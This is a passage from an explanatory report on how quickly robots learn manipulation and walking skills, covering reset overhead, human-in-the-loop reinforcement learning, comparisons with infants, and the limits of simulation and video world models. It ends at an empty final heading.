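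Animals that walk and run are closer to the square-root rule. In *Scaling of sensorimotor delays in terrestrial mammals*, More and Donelan (2018) compared animals from a five-gram shrew to a five-tonne elephant. Leg length varies about 100-fold over this range, but their formula implies that an elephant's stride lasts only about seven times as long as a shrew's. The fastest reflex takes about 10 milliseconds in the shrew and 180 in the elephant.

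Shrinking most robots wouldn't speed up practice much, because the objects they handle stay the same size. A glass falls off a table at the same speed whatever the robot's size, and a tiny robot couldn't pick it up. Engineers could shrink the whole scene, and in a quarter-scale kitchen every fall and swing would take half as long. But water clings to the sides of a very small cup and cloth folds differently at that scale, so the practice might not transfer to a full-size kitchen. Small robots make more sense for small work, such as assembling electronics.

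### Resets, breakage and supervision

Before a robot can repeat a task, somebody has to reset the scene by pulling out the plug, refilling the cup or crumpling the towel. One session in the *Mulligan* experiments took 5.2 hours to produce 104 minutes of recorded motion, so only a third of the session was practice. Engineers can automate some resets. A second arm could pull out the plug, and a robot that learns to put a block into a box could also learn to take it out again. Cleaning up after a robot spills a jug of milk is much harder to automate.

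Practice wears out joints and gripper pads, and a robot that is still learning has more collisions than a trained one. Lower speeds and limits on force protect the equipment but allow fewer attempts per hour. Safety also slows practice, because the arm usually has to stop before a person reaches into the workspace to reset the scene.

Zhou and colleagues cite an OpenAI project that needed 16 people and 16 tracking cameras to train a robot hand with reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues built their own video-game benchmark partly to avoid needing so much staff and equipment. An earlier version of the full system pressed real keys with mechanical pressers, but these were noisy and the game would have needed three of them. The final version sends key presses electronically and has no moving parts to wear out.

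Training was still slow. In this July 2026 study, an agent learned the game *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. It trained for ten million steps in each of three set-ups:

| Set-up | Training time | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 days | 263.2 |
| Camera pointed at the screen | 8.2 days | 18.8 |
| Camera and emulated keyboard | 19.1 days | 17.1 |

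With the physical camera and keyboard added, the same number of steps took about 64 times as long, and the agent learned much less from each step.

Not all of these delays are physical limits. Zhou and colleagues ran the full system's game at 60 frames per second, a standard rate for human players. They made the emulated keyboard hold each key down for 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists, although the hardware could have sent key presses almost instantly. Ten million presses of that length would take 13.5 days, though the agent could choose not to press a key. The 19 days are a fair measure of learning at a human pace, but a machine built for speed could probably play the same game much faster.

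### Counting time instead of data

Johns (2021), in *Back to Reality for Imitation Learning*, argued that researchers should judge robot learning by the time it takes rather than the amount of data it uses, and proposed two measures. *Clock time efficiency* is how fast a robot learns in real time, which might matter most to a factory that wants to start production. *Human time efficiency* is how fast it learns relative to the time a person spends supervising it. A household might accept a robot that takes all night to learn, as long as nobody has to watch it.

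Which of two methods is more efficient can depend on whether we count attempts, elapsed time or human labour. Suppose one method needs 100 ten-second attempts, each followed by a 20-second reset by hand, while another needs 200 ten-second attempts but no resets. The first is twice as data-efficient, but it takes 50 minutes, including 33 minutes of manual work. The second takes 33 minutes and requires no manual work.

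Johns examined 19 papers on imitation learning from a leading robot-learning conference in 2020. None measured success against clock time or human time. He judged that 13 of the methods would need regular resets in practice, and eight papers reported only simulations, where resets take no human effort. He still recommended simulation for large comparisons, but wanted benchmarks to add a fixed time for each reset a person would have to do by hand.

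Some researchers now report how long training or data collection took. Liu and colleagues gave their plug-inserting robot eight minutes of training, and Kernbach and colleagues spent 68 minutes recording connector insertions. It's unclear whether Johns's paper influenced this reporting. Not everyone reports times, however. Cao and colleagues, for example, describe their real-robot training data by the number of demonstrations, about 50 per task. The eight minutes of training also exclude the work of writing the rules that steered the arm back when it strayed, which Johns's argument suggests researchers should count.

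### Which delays can engineers remove?

| Delay | How far engineers can reduce it |
|---|---|
| Falling, swinging, flowing and setting | Not at all for a given object and method, though the robot can sometimes do other work while it waits |
| Acceleration and motor heat | Partly, with lighter arms, stronger motors and better cooling |
| The slow pace of teleoperation | Mostly; real robots have reached two to three times the original speed |
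| Processing camera images | Mostly, with faster computers and cameras |
| Resets, repairs and supervision | Almost entirely for some tasks, very little for messy ones |

The *Mulligan* session gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Without any overhead, its 5.2 hours would shrink to 104 minutes. If the robot also moved twice as fast without failing more often, the session would take 52 minutes, a sixth of the original time. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes perfect resets and no breakdowns, and because the task is a tight insertion, where the faster parcel-handling policy failed most. Going much beyond sixfold would require still faster movement, and contact, settling and other events that a faster computer cannot shorten would take up more and more of the remaining time.

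## How much can one robot learn from an hour of practice?

Once engineers have cut the waiting and sped up the movements, a lone robot can learn faster only by learning more from each hour of practice, which reduces the number of hours a skill needs (E). By 2026 a robot arm could learn some short tasks in about an hour, given a few dozen demonstrations and a person standing by. But these tasks are narrow, and much of what the robot needs to know comes from people and other robots.

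### Using the same experience many times

A robot can learn from the same attempt more than once. Many reinforcement-learning systems store every step of practice in a *replay buffer*, which records the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. A neural network called the critic learns from these records to predict how well an attempt will turn out. Each update moves its estimate Q(s, a) closer to

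r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early success worth more than late success. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly.

Suppose an attempt to insert a plug takes 100 steps and earns a reward of 1 on the last. At first the critic learns only that the last step is good. Further updates pass this value back to step 99, then to step 98, and so on. The robot doesn't have to repeat the attempt, because the critic can train on the same recording hundreds of times.

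The *update-to-data ratio* is the number of critic updates per new step of experience. It is usually 1, but Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, used 20 to teach a four-legged robot to walk. The robot acted 20 times a second, and a laptop ran 20 critic updates between actions. In all four runs on a flat floor, the robot learned to walk within 20,000 steps of experience, which is about 17 minutes of data and took 20 minutes to collect. The robot also learned on a mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a thick layer of bark.

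A high ratio can harm learning because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. If it overrates an action, extra updates spread the error to earlier steps. In simulation, Smith and colleagues found that several standard ways of restraining the critic reduced this problem. They also needed software that could run 400 updates a second, or 20 every twentieth of a second. Their first version ran 700 a second on a workstation but was too slow on the laptop, so they rewrote it to reach 2,400. A faster computer can therefore help a robot learn more from each hour of practice.

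### Learning to predict what happens next

A robot can also use its practice to learn a model of what its actions do. In DayDreamer, a 2022 project by Philipp Wu and colleagues, a four-legged robot collected data while a network learned to predict the results of its actions. The system generated imagined experience from these predictions and trained the policy on it. The robot kept practising throughout, so new data could correct the model. (Training a policy inside such a model without the robot is a different matter.)

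DayDreamer's robot learned to walk in an hour, using about 72,000 control steps by Smith and colleagues' count. Their own robot, which learned without a world model, needed less than a third as many, but it had less to learn. It had a ready-made routine for getting up after a fall, whereas DayDreamer's robot started on its back and had to learn to roll over and stand up.

Earlier projects had needed 1.5 to 2 hours to teach a simpler legged robot to walk, except for one in 2019 that took about ten minutes. That project also used a learned model, but its engineers had supplied smooth, repeating leg movements that the robot only had to adjust. Practice times therefore depend heavily on what engineers build in, so the fall from two hours to 20 minutes overstates the progress in learning methods if what they built in also changed.

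### Demonstrations and corrections

Walking is a convenient task for reinforcement learning because the robot gets a score at every time step for how fast it moves. When the task is to insert a plug into a socket, the robot scores only if the plug goes in. Every attempt before the first success scores 0, so the critic, which estimates future reward, has no value to pass back to earlier steps.

Demonstrations provide those first successes. SERL, the method that failed the eight-minute plug test, did better with more time on its own tasks. In 2024, given 20 demonstrations of each task, it took 20 minutes to learn to insert a circuit board and 31 minutes to learn to route a cable.

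Its successor, HIL-SERL, also accepts corrections during practice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure that works roughly like this:

1. A person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
2. The robot practises while a person watches and takes over when it needs help.
3. Each update draws half its data from the store of demonstrations and half from the store of practice.
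4. The robot receives the updated policy at intervals and carries on.

HIL-SERL's critic scores actions by how the attempt turns out, so the policy can improve on its human teacher. DAgger would instead treat the human's action as correct. HIL-SERL reached near-perfect success within 1 to 2.5 hours of training on tasks such as fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Policies that only imitated the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often and took 1.8 times as long to complete the tasks.

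A takeover also implies that the robot was doing something wrong just before it. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this by lowering the critic's rating of up to ten actions before each takeover. It also keeps the policy close to actions that people have chosen in similar situations, but lets it search freely within that range. The robot arm started each of five tasks with 20 demonstrations, reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and finished with success rates between 91.7% and 100%. One task was to pick up a plug from the table and insert it, which is harder than starting with the plug in the gripper.

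### Practising only the difficult part

Those systems train a fairly small policy for one task. Robotics companies increasingly start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model can often do most of a task but fumbles the final movements that need millimetre precision. Retraining the whole network on a few hours of practice would be slow and probably waste much of the data.

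Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, leave the large model unchanged and train a much smaller network to adjust its movements. Their method, RLT, compresses what the large model has extracted from the images into a short list of numbers. The small network receives this list, along with the large model's proposed movements ã, and produces its own version a. Training favours movements with a high value of

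Q(a) − β × (distance between a and ã)²

where β sets the penalty for departing from the proposal. During training, the method hides the proposal half of the time so that the small network can't simply copy it.

Two other choices help RLT learn from little data. It makes five updates per new step, and it treats ten steps as a single decision. In an insertion that takes 500 steps, the critic then has to pass the final reward back through only 50 decisions.

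Xu and colleagues tested the method on a screw, a zip tie, an Ethernet cable and a charger. Each task took 400 to 1,000 practice episodes, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of data. The success rate on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. Before practice, the large model inserted the Ethernet cable reliably but often approached the port, backed off and tried again. After practice, the robot pushed the connector in and wiggled it if it stuck, which no demonstration had shown. Half of its insertions were faster than every demonstration by the expert operators.

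Those hours leave out resets and other overhead. Early in the Ethernet experiment, five minutes of data on the insertion itself took about 40 minutes to collect. A person also had to label each attempt as a success or failure and decide when the small network should take over. The operator could also correct the robot, but Xu and colleagues don't report the number of corrections.

The researchers also tried HIL-SERL on the Ethernet task with the same amount of data, and it failed to learn. Two of them had helped to build HIL-SERL, so unfamiliarity with the method probably wasn't the reason. They suggest that it failed because the robot made 50 decisions a second rather than the original ten, and because its movements were not confined within a boundary. A method that learns one task in an hour may therefore fail to learn a similar task after a seemingly minor change in the set-up.

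### The price of reliability

The most reliable results took much longer. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, trained policies for eight tasks, including folding towels, pouring nuts and removing squeezed oranges from a juicer. Nobody corrected the robots during an attempt, though on all but one task a person recorded whether it had succeeded. Training had three stages:

| Stage | Data from all eight tasks | Average success afterwards |
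|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 12.5 hours | 67.8% |
| Practising in rounds, with training between them | 45.3 hours | 91.8% |
| Practising with only the current policy's data | 39.5 hours | 100% |

The second stage took about two hours of robot time for each percentage point gained, and the third took nearly five. Tasks took about 12 hours each in total on average, but this varied a lot. Towel folding took 24.5 hours and 1,950 episodes.

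The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test trials, but most were tested only 50 times. A policy that fails 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of passing 50 trials in a row. One towel-folding policy succeeded in all 250 of its trials, which is stronger evidence, but a policy that fails 1% of the time also has about an 8% chance of doing that. A factory that can tolerate only one failure in 10,000 would need far more testing, and probably more practice.

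### Starting from anywhere on the table

Fast learning is easier when every attempt starts in nearly the same way. In HIL-SERL's cable-clipping task, the object's starting position varied by four centimetres and its angle by ten degrees. *Mulligan*, the October 2026 Stanford paper on choosing which episodes to practise, includes a nut-threading task in which the nut can lie at any angle in an area of about 25 by 46 centimetres, roughly 70 times the area in the cable-clipping task.

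In a simulated nut task, HIL-SERL reached 94% success when the nut started in a narrow strip and the peg stayed put, but only 2% when the nut's starting area was wide and the peg moved too.

The Stanford team noticed that failures cluster by starting position. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time, and a quarter of the positions accounted for 95% of its failures. Collecting data evenly across the table would waste much of the operator's time on positions the policy could already handle. After each round, the operator therefore puts the objects back where the policy failed and uses the remaining episodes for positions where the policy has rarely been tested.

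Sometimes the operator also records a full demonstration from the place where the robot failed. If a robot drops a pen, a correction teaches it to pick the pen up again, while a full demonstration teaches it not to drop the pen. A critic trained on all the attempts, including failures, later chooses the best of several movements that the policy proposes.

The comparison method was human-gated DAgger with randomly chosen starting positions and the same number of episodes. After five rounds, the team tested both policies 50 times on each task:

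| Task | Random starts, DAgger | Mulligan with critic | Corrections in Mulligan's data | Extra full demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a marker pen | 42% | 76% | 9.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Threading a nut onto a peg | 62% | 72% | 9.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| Routing a cable through two clips | 18% | 34% | 75 minutes | 21 minutes |

Only the difference on the marker task is large enough to rule out luck with much confidence. Over all rounds, however, choosing the starting positions improved success on every task by 6 to 12 percentage points, even without the critic. The robot also needed less help as the policies improved. On the marker task, the time spent on corrections fell from 2.4 minutes in the first round of practice to 1.1 in the fifth. On the cable task it fell only from 17 minutes to 15, and the final policy still failed in two of every three attempts.

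### Comparing the budgets

*Mulligan* also compares how much data and robot time earlier systems used. The rows below include ConRFT, a 2025 method that fine-tunes a vision-language-action model with reinforcement learning and human corrections.

| System and task | Initial demonstrations | Human corrections | Practice data | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, inserting a circuit board | 20 | None | Not stated | 20 minutes |
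| HIL-SERL, clipping a cable | 20 | Not counted | 28,000 steps, including corrections | 1.25 hours |
| ConRFT, inserting a wheel | 30 | Not counted | 80 to 120 episodes | 1 hour |
| RL-100, folding a box | 200 | None | 794 episodes | 15.3 hours |
| Mulligan, inserting a marker pen | 100 | 9.5 minutes | 250 episodes | 91 minutes of recorded motion |

Mulligan's 91 minutes and HIL-SERL's 75 measure different things. HIL-SERL's training time includes scripted movements, planned stops and computing. Mulligan's counts only recorded motion, so it leaves out the time the operator spent placing objects, resetting the scene and pausing. The one session the team timed took 5.2 hours, three times as long as its recorded motion. At that ratio, the marker task's 91 minutes of motion would have taken about 4.5 hours.

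Even a factor of three may be too low for the marker task. The timed session contained 200 episodes of cable routing, each with about a minute of overhead. Placing a pen and its holder probably takes about as long as placing a rope and two clips, but the marker episodes were only half as long. With a minute of overhead per episode, the marker task's 350 episodes, including the initial demonstrations, would have taken more than seven hours, not counting test trials.

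The shortest times in the table come from tasks with very little variation. The tasks and starting ranges differ too much for the table to show which system learns fastest. Researchers have also recorded human help poorly. Neither HIL-SERL nor ConRFT reports how many corrections people made, so nobody can tell how much of the learning came from the robot's own practice.

### How infants compare

In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), the developmental psychologist Karen Adolph and her colleagues found that infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour of free play. In the 17 minutes of data that the four-legged robot needed, an infant would take about 670 steps and fall about five times. Infants keep practising at this rate for months, and with six active hours a day, they would take about 14,000 steps and fall about 100 times each day.

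The robot seems to have learned much faster than infants do, but its task was easier. It had four legs, and in each training run it only had to move forward on one kind of ground. Infants balance on two legs while their bodies grow. They learn to turn, stop, carry toys and step around furniture, and they have to decide where to go.

Both also start with a lot of help. Evolution has shaped the infant's body, reflexes and brain, and a foal, which can walk within hours of birth, shows how much an animal can inherit. By the time infants take their first steps, they have spent about a year kicking, sitting and usually crawling. The robot began with random weights, but Smith and colleagues had limited each joint to a small range around a sensible standing posture. When they removed this limit in simulation, the robot made no progress.

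A robot that starts from a vision-language-action model gets most of its prior knowledge from pretraining. Such models learn from up to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, while an infant has been awake for about 4,000 hours by its first birthday. But infants also inherit prior knowledge from evolution, and nobody knows how many hours of robot data that is worth, so we can't conclude from these figures that infants learn more from each hour.

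### What the short training times leave out

Each of these practice runs teaches one task, and some of the skills transfer poorly. In the RL-100 experiments, a policy trained to pour nuts also succeeded at pouring water 90% of the time without further practice. But with a container of a different shape, it succeeded only 60% of the time, even after one to three more hours of training.

The episodes are also short. The parts of the tasks that RLT practised last 5 to 20 seconds, so a robot could fit at least 180 attempts into an hour if resets took no time. Tidying a kitchen might take half an hour, so 400 to 1,000 episodes would take 200 to 500 hours. A robot could reduce this by practising the difficult parts separately, as RLT does, but somebody has to identify those parts and set them up. Some mistakes show up only later, for example when a badly stacked plate falls over.

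The largest omission from these practice times is pretraining. Before RLT's robot started practising, its large model had learned from a large collection of demonstrations, and then from 1 to 10 hours more on the task itself. Suppose the general training took 20,000 hours. If the robot learned only one skill afterwards, five hours of practice would be a trivial part of the total. If the same model supported 10,000 skills, the general training would come to two hours per skill. Large-scale pretraining therefore makes most sense when many robots or tasks can use the result.

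This also affects the comparison between connected robots and an isolated learner, because a robot that practises alone on top of a pretrained model still benefits from thousands of hours that people and other robots have already put in. The walking robots come closer to learning in isolation, though they too relied on their engineers' choices. RLT's results show that a robot can refine a skill quickly after others have taught it the basics, but they give little indication of how long it would take to learn those basics alone.

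## Can simulated practice replace real practice?

A robot that learns alone lacks the thousands of hours of experience behind a pretrained model, but it could practise in a simulator, a program that calculates the effects of its actions. Simulation has replaced nearly all the real practice that legged robots need for walking. It has helped less with handling objects, because small errors in the simulated physics matter more when things touch, bend or flow.

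### Years of practice in an hour

A simulator divides time into short steps. At each step it takes the positions and speeds of all the objects and the forces on them, works out which objects touch, and calculates where everything will be a few milliseconds later. The calculation can take less time than those few milliseconds, and one computer can simulate thousands of robots at once.

Suppose 4,096 virtual robots each run at ten times real speed:

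4,096 × 10 = 40,960 robot-hours per hour

In this simulation, G rises from at most 1 for a physical robot to 40,960, or about 4.7 years of practice in an hour. At that rate, 1,000 hours of practice would take 88 seconds. The minimum learning time falls much less. If a skill needs 20 successive rounds of half an hour, extra virtual robots don't shorten a round, but running the simulation at ten times real speed cuts each round to three minutes. Learning the skill then takes at least an hour instead of ten.

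Resets are instant in a simulator, and falls cause no damage. The program can also replay the same situation with a different action each time, which provides the information about untried actions that recordings lack.

Much of simulation's speed comes from graphics processors. *Physical AI* reports that Isaac Gym, a 2021 system that runs both the physics and the training on a single graphics processor, was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as set-ups that simulated on ordinary processors. Policies that use cameras learn more slowly because the computer has to draw every image. Simulators can also mass-produce demonstrations. For its humanoid model GR00T N1, NVIDIA generated 780,000 demonstrations, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration, in 11 hours.

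### Training in many slightly wrong worlds

The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical machine. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, traces it to a mismatch between two functions:

next state in simulation = f_sim(x, u, e)

next state in reality = f_real(x, u)

Here x is the current state, u is the robot's command, and e is the simulator's settings, such as mass and friction. If the real gripper is more slippery than the simulated one, the same command has a different result.

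Skills learned in simulation can fail on a real robot because the simulated physics is wrong, because the simulated camera images look unlike real ones, or because the robot meets objects and positions that training never covered. The simulator may also count a failure as success, such as a plug that reaches the right depth but would fall out of a real socket.

Engineers seldom know the true friction or motor delay exactly. *Domain randomisation* deals with this by training the policy under many different values. Each simulated episode draws new settings ξ at random, and training looks for the policy with the highest average score over all of them:

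maximise the average over ξ of J(policy, ξ)

where J is the policy's expected score under the settings ξ. If the policy works across the whole range, it should also work in reality, provided that reality falls within the range.

OpenAI made the method famous in 2018, when it trained a policy to turn a block in a robot hand's fingers until the correct face pointed the right way. The policy had about 100 years of simulated practice in around 50 hours. In simulation it typically reached the test's maximum of 50 correct turns in a row. On the real hand its median was 13, while a policy trained without randomisation had a median of zero. However, randomisation made learning much less sample-efficient, since a policy trained without it needed only about three years of simulated practice to do well in the simulator.

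In 2019 the hand moved on to a Rubik's cube, after roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. This time the program automatically widened the range of each setting whenever the policy succeeded within the current range. According to *Physical AI*, in ten trials the hand solved cubes that needed 15 face turns six times and the hardest cubes, which needed 26 turns, twice. The cube contained sensors and a conventional algorithm chose the turns, so the policy only had to learn to carry them out.

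Randomising a simulator's properties over too wide a range produces overcautious policies. Randomisation also covers only errors in the properties that engineers think to vary. If a simulator doesn't model how a cable twists, varying the friction won't make up for it.

### Why walking transfers so well

Legged robots needed far less simulated practice. In 2022 Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a walking policy using thousands of simulated four-legged robots. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven ground. Smith and colleagues' real robot also learned to walk in 20 minutes, so simulation didn't save much time. But the simulated robots practiced far more in that time, on difficult ground, and nobody had to pick them up when they fell.

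By 2026, walking policies trained entirely in simulation routinely worked on real robots without further training. Figure, for example, collected years' worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours. When the company put the policy on a real humanoid, the robot walked "with no tweaks or changes" (Lee, 2026, *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*).

Some real data still goes into the simulator. Real motors don't deliver exactly the commanded torque, so engineers may record their behaviour and train a network to reproduce it. The ASAP method applies a similar correction to a whole humanoid. It runs a policy on the real robot, trains a network to make the simulated motion match the recordings, and then retrains the policy in the corrected simulator.

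Walking is easy to simulate partly because "the floor doesn't do anything", according to a robotics executive whom Lee quotes. The robot's body moves in complicated ways, but engineers know its dimensions and weight, and the ground mostly stays still.

### How errors build up over a task

A simulator that is almost right at every step can still be badly wrong about a whole task. The *simulation lemma*, from work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in the late 1990s, gives an upper bound on the error over the whole task.

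Take a task of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest probability, at any step, that the simulator and reality move to different states after the same action in the same state. (Formally, ε is the total variation distance between the two distributions of next states.) By step t, the probability that a simulated run and a real one have parted is at most (t − 1)ε. Once they have parted, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step. Adding this up over all the steps gives

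difference in expected total reward ≤ ε × H(H − 1) / 2

With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5 for a task of 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it is about 500, or half of all the reward available. The bound grows quadratically with the number of steps, like the errors of a policy that only imitates. If only success at the end counts, the simulated and real success rates can differ by at most εH. That is 10 percentage points for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing because two success rates can never differ by more than that.

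Choosing a policy by its simulated score can double the loss from simulator error, because the simulator may score the chosen policy too high and a better one too low. Reinforcement learning also tends to find the simulator's mistakes. If a simulated block sticks to a finger when it should slide off, training rewards the policy for using that flaw just as it would reward a real skill.

The lemma overstates the effect of small errors because it treats a slightly different state as a completely different one. Suppose instead that the simulator adds an error of 0.1 mm at each step, and that each step also multiplies the existing error by L. If the robot's corrections shrink errors, with L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 1 mm. If errors grow, with L = 1.1, the total reaches about 116 mm after 50 steps. A walking robot constantly corrects its balance, which tends to keep errors small. But when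 a plug catches on the rim of a socket, a tiny difference in position can determine whether it slides in or jams.

### Contact, cloth, liquids and people

Solid objects can't overlap, and friction holds two surfaces together until the sideways force becomes too large. These abrupt changes are hard to compute, so MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, softens them and lets objects sink slightly into each other. This is harmless for many tasks, but when a part has to fit tightly into a hole, the simulated part may slide into place where the real one would jam. Engineers can catch some of these false successes by replaying them with smaller time steps and discarding any that then fail.

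Cloth is also hard to simulate because it can touch itself almost anywhere. One method guarantees, under certain assumptions, that simulated cloth never passes through itself, but somebody still has to measure how stiff and slippery each garment is. Neural networks can learn to predict how cloth and liquids move, and one network ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the program that produced its training data. However, these predictions become less accurate over long runs and are unreliable in situations unlike the training data.

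People are even harder to simulate, because no equation predicts whether a child will reach for the cup a robot is filling. Lee argues that most valuable robot work involves objects or people that nobody can simulate well enough, so he doubts that general-purpose robots will be in widespread commercial use within the next few years.

### What simulation has done for handling objects

Simulated practice works fairly well for manipulation when the result depends mainly on where things are, and less well when it depends on force. Lee therefore draws too sharp a line in saying that simulation can teach locomotion but not manipulation, such as folding a T-shirt.

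*Physical AI* describes several successes of the first kind. One project, SplatSim, used scans of real scenes to produce realistic camera images. Policies trained only on its simulated data succeeded in 86.25% of real trials, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. Another project pretrained a robot model on 630,000 simulated trajectories and matched π0, a well-known model pretrained mostly on data from real robots.

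Practising in a range of similar simulated scenes can prepare a policy better than practising in an exact copy of the real one. In one experiment, policies trained in a single faithful replica succeeded 25% of the time in the original scene, compared with 90% for policies trained across scenes with different but comparable objects and layouts.

Small simulator errors still cause failures when the gripper has to touch something precisely. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, tested a simulation-trained policy after raising the table by 6 mm. With a rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of trials, and 53.3% ended in a safety stop. With the same policy and a flexible gripper, it lifted the object in 63.3% of trials, and 16.7% ended in a safety stop. Softer hardware can therefore make up for some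 of the simulator's errors.

Mixing simulated and real data often works better than using either alone. In one study of a robot arm and a humanoid, adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38%. In another, on pushing objects, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data was scarce, and accurate physics mattered more than realistic images. The gains levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew.

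### Practising inside a video model

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given an action. DayDreamer's robot learned one from its own practice, but many newer world models are first trained on large collections of video and robot recordings. They generate video of what the robot's cameras would see. Engineers don't have to write equations for cloth or water, but they also can't fix a mistake by correcting a friction value, because the physics is spread across the network's weights.

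Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, used a world model to improve a robot arm at stacking blocks, opening books, erasing marks, scooping snacks and drawing circles. They ran two rounds of the following procedure:

1. The policy attempts each type of task 50 times on the real robot.
2. The world model trains on these recordings, including the failures.
3. The policy acts inside the world model, which generates 500 imagined attempts per task.
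4. Another model picks out the imagined attempts that appear to succeed.
5. The policy trains on the real and imagined successes.

The average success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points. Training on the real successes alone accounted for about 28 of these points, and the imagined practice added 11.6.

The recorded failures mattered because a model that has seen mostly successful demonstrations tends to predict success. Guo and colleagues tested this on 50 clips of the robot touching objects, 20 of which ended in failure. A world model trained further on expert demonstrations alone predicted success in 11 of those 20. After it had also trained on the robot's own attempts, it wrongly predicted success in only one.

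Many world models still have this problem. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a case from the WorldOracle benchmark in which a real arm missed a piece of fruit but the model's video showed the gripper lifting it. The benchmark's developers found such errors in seven leading models. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position but only 45.4 for the object it was handling. On another measure, its accuracy over the complete sequence was half its accuracy over the first 30 seconds.

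Policies trained in world models have nevertheless improved on real robots. *Dream to Remember* trained its world model once, on six hours of remote-controlled play, and used the real robot only for testing while the policy learned. *WoVR+* collected 120 real attempts per task before training the policy in the model, while *GroundedDream* built its model from 80 real trajectories. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) and *HaWMPO* (2026) also report gains. The table gives the average improvement over the starting policy for each.

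| Work | Real-robot tasks | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 5 types | 39.2, including real practice |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 4 | 31.7 |
| *Dream to Remember* (2026) | 3 | 30 |
| *GroundedDream* (2026) | 4 | 20.0 |
| *WoVR+* (2026) | 6 | 16.6 |
| *HaWMPO* | 2 | 12.5 |

The smallest gain was five extra successes in 40 trials, which could easily be luck. Even the larger gains left the robots far from reliable, and the *WoVR+* policy still failed in 44% of its trials. Practice in a poor world model may not help at all. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), practice in one existing model left performance unchanged or worse on two of four real tasks, while practice in a model that followed the robot's actions more accurately improved performance on all four.

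### Testing policies without the robot

World models may be more useful for comparing policies than for training them, since a comparison only needs the better policy to score higher. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared eight versions of a Google robot policy inside a video model and on real robots, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The model ranked the versions correctly but underestimated their success rates, so an engineer could use it to choose a version but not to decide whether that version was reliable enough to sell.

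*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) found an even closer match, with a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates across six policies. The model received each policy's sequence of actions and predicted the outcome. This is an easier test than letting the policy react to the model's own images, because then an early error can change every later action.

Most of these tests are short. Guo and colleagues' imagined attempts lasted up to 20 seconds. 爱范儿's *机器人运动会散场后，自变量给机器人建了一座虚拟训练场* (2026) reports that a Chinese world model called WALL-SS can simulate pouring and tidying for 60 seconds, and that policies which do well in it often do well on real robots. Tidying a whole kitchen would take many times as long.

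### Vedder and Sutton on simulation

Vedder expects robot training to develop as language model training did, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning second. Most of the computing for training language models now goes into reinforcement learning. For robots, he calls this second stage "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which engineers would rebuild real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, train the policy there, and return it to the robot.

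Some evidence supports the second stage. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), reinforcement learning alone raised a model's success on a set of simulated tasks from 1.6% to 74.4%. The model's success on the longest tasks rose from 0.4% to 39.0% before it had trained on them. The paper also reports that the skills transferred to a real robot.

Rebuilding scenes by hand would be too slow for thousands of homes, but AI systems have begun to automate the work. *Physical AI* describes an agent running GPT-6 Astra that turned video of a robot's workspace into a simulation and then wrote a program to control the robot. The agent succeeded at 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and at 8 of those 10 on real arms. On a harder benchmark, which required agents to rebuild both the scene and the demonstrated behaviour, the best system succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared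 with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help.

Richard Sutton rejects much of this approach and calls synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their *big world hypothesis* is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. Any simulation therefore leaves out nearly everything, including the wear in a particular robot's motors and what the people around it are thinking, so the robot has to keep learning about the part of the world it is in.

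Javed adds that simulators depend on human experts. If someone wanted a drone to navigate by echolocation like a bat, an expert would first have to work out what data to generate. When the interviewer objects that self-driving companies have used simulation successfully, Javed replies that large teams of engineers had to repeatedly find and fix the simulator's errors. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

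A robot learning to open drawers doesn't need a simulator that captures the whole world, which Sutton is right to say is impossible. The simulator only has to get right the things that change what the robot should do, such as a catch that makes the drawer stick. Javed raises a stronger objection, that someone has to discover the catch and add it, and that this work grows with the number of tasks. If AI agents can easily make these repairs, Vedder's plan becomes much more plausible. Guo and colleagues' method uses the robot's own failures to correct the model, which is closer to what Sutton and Javed want, although people still choose the tasks and reset the scene.

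### How much real data is still necessary?

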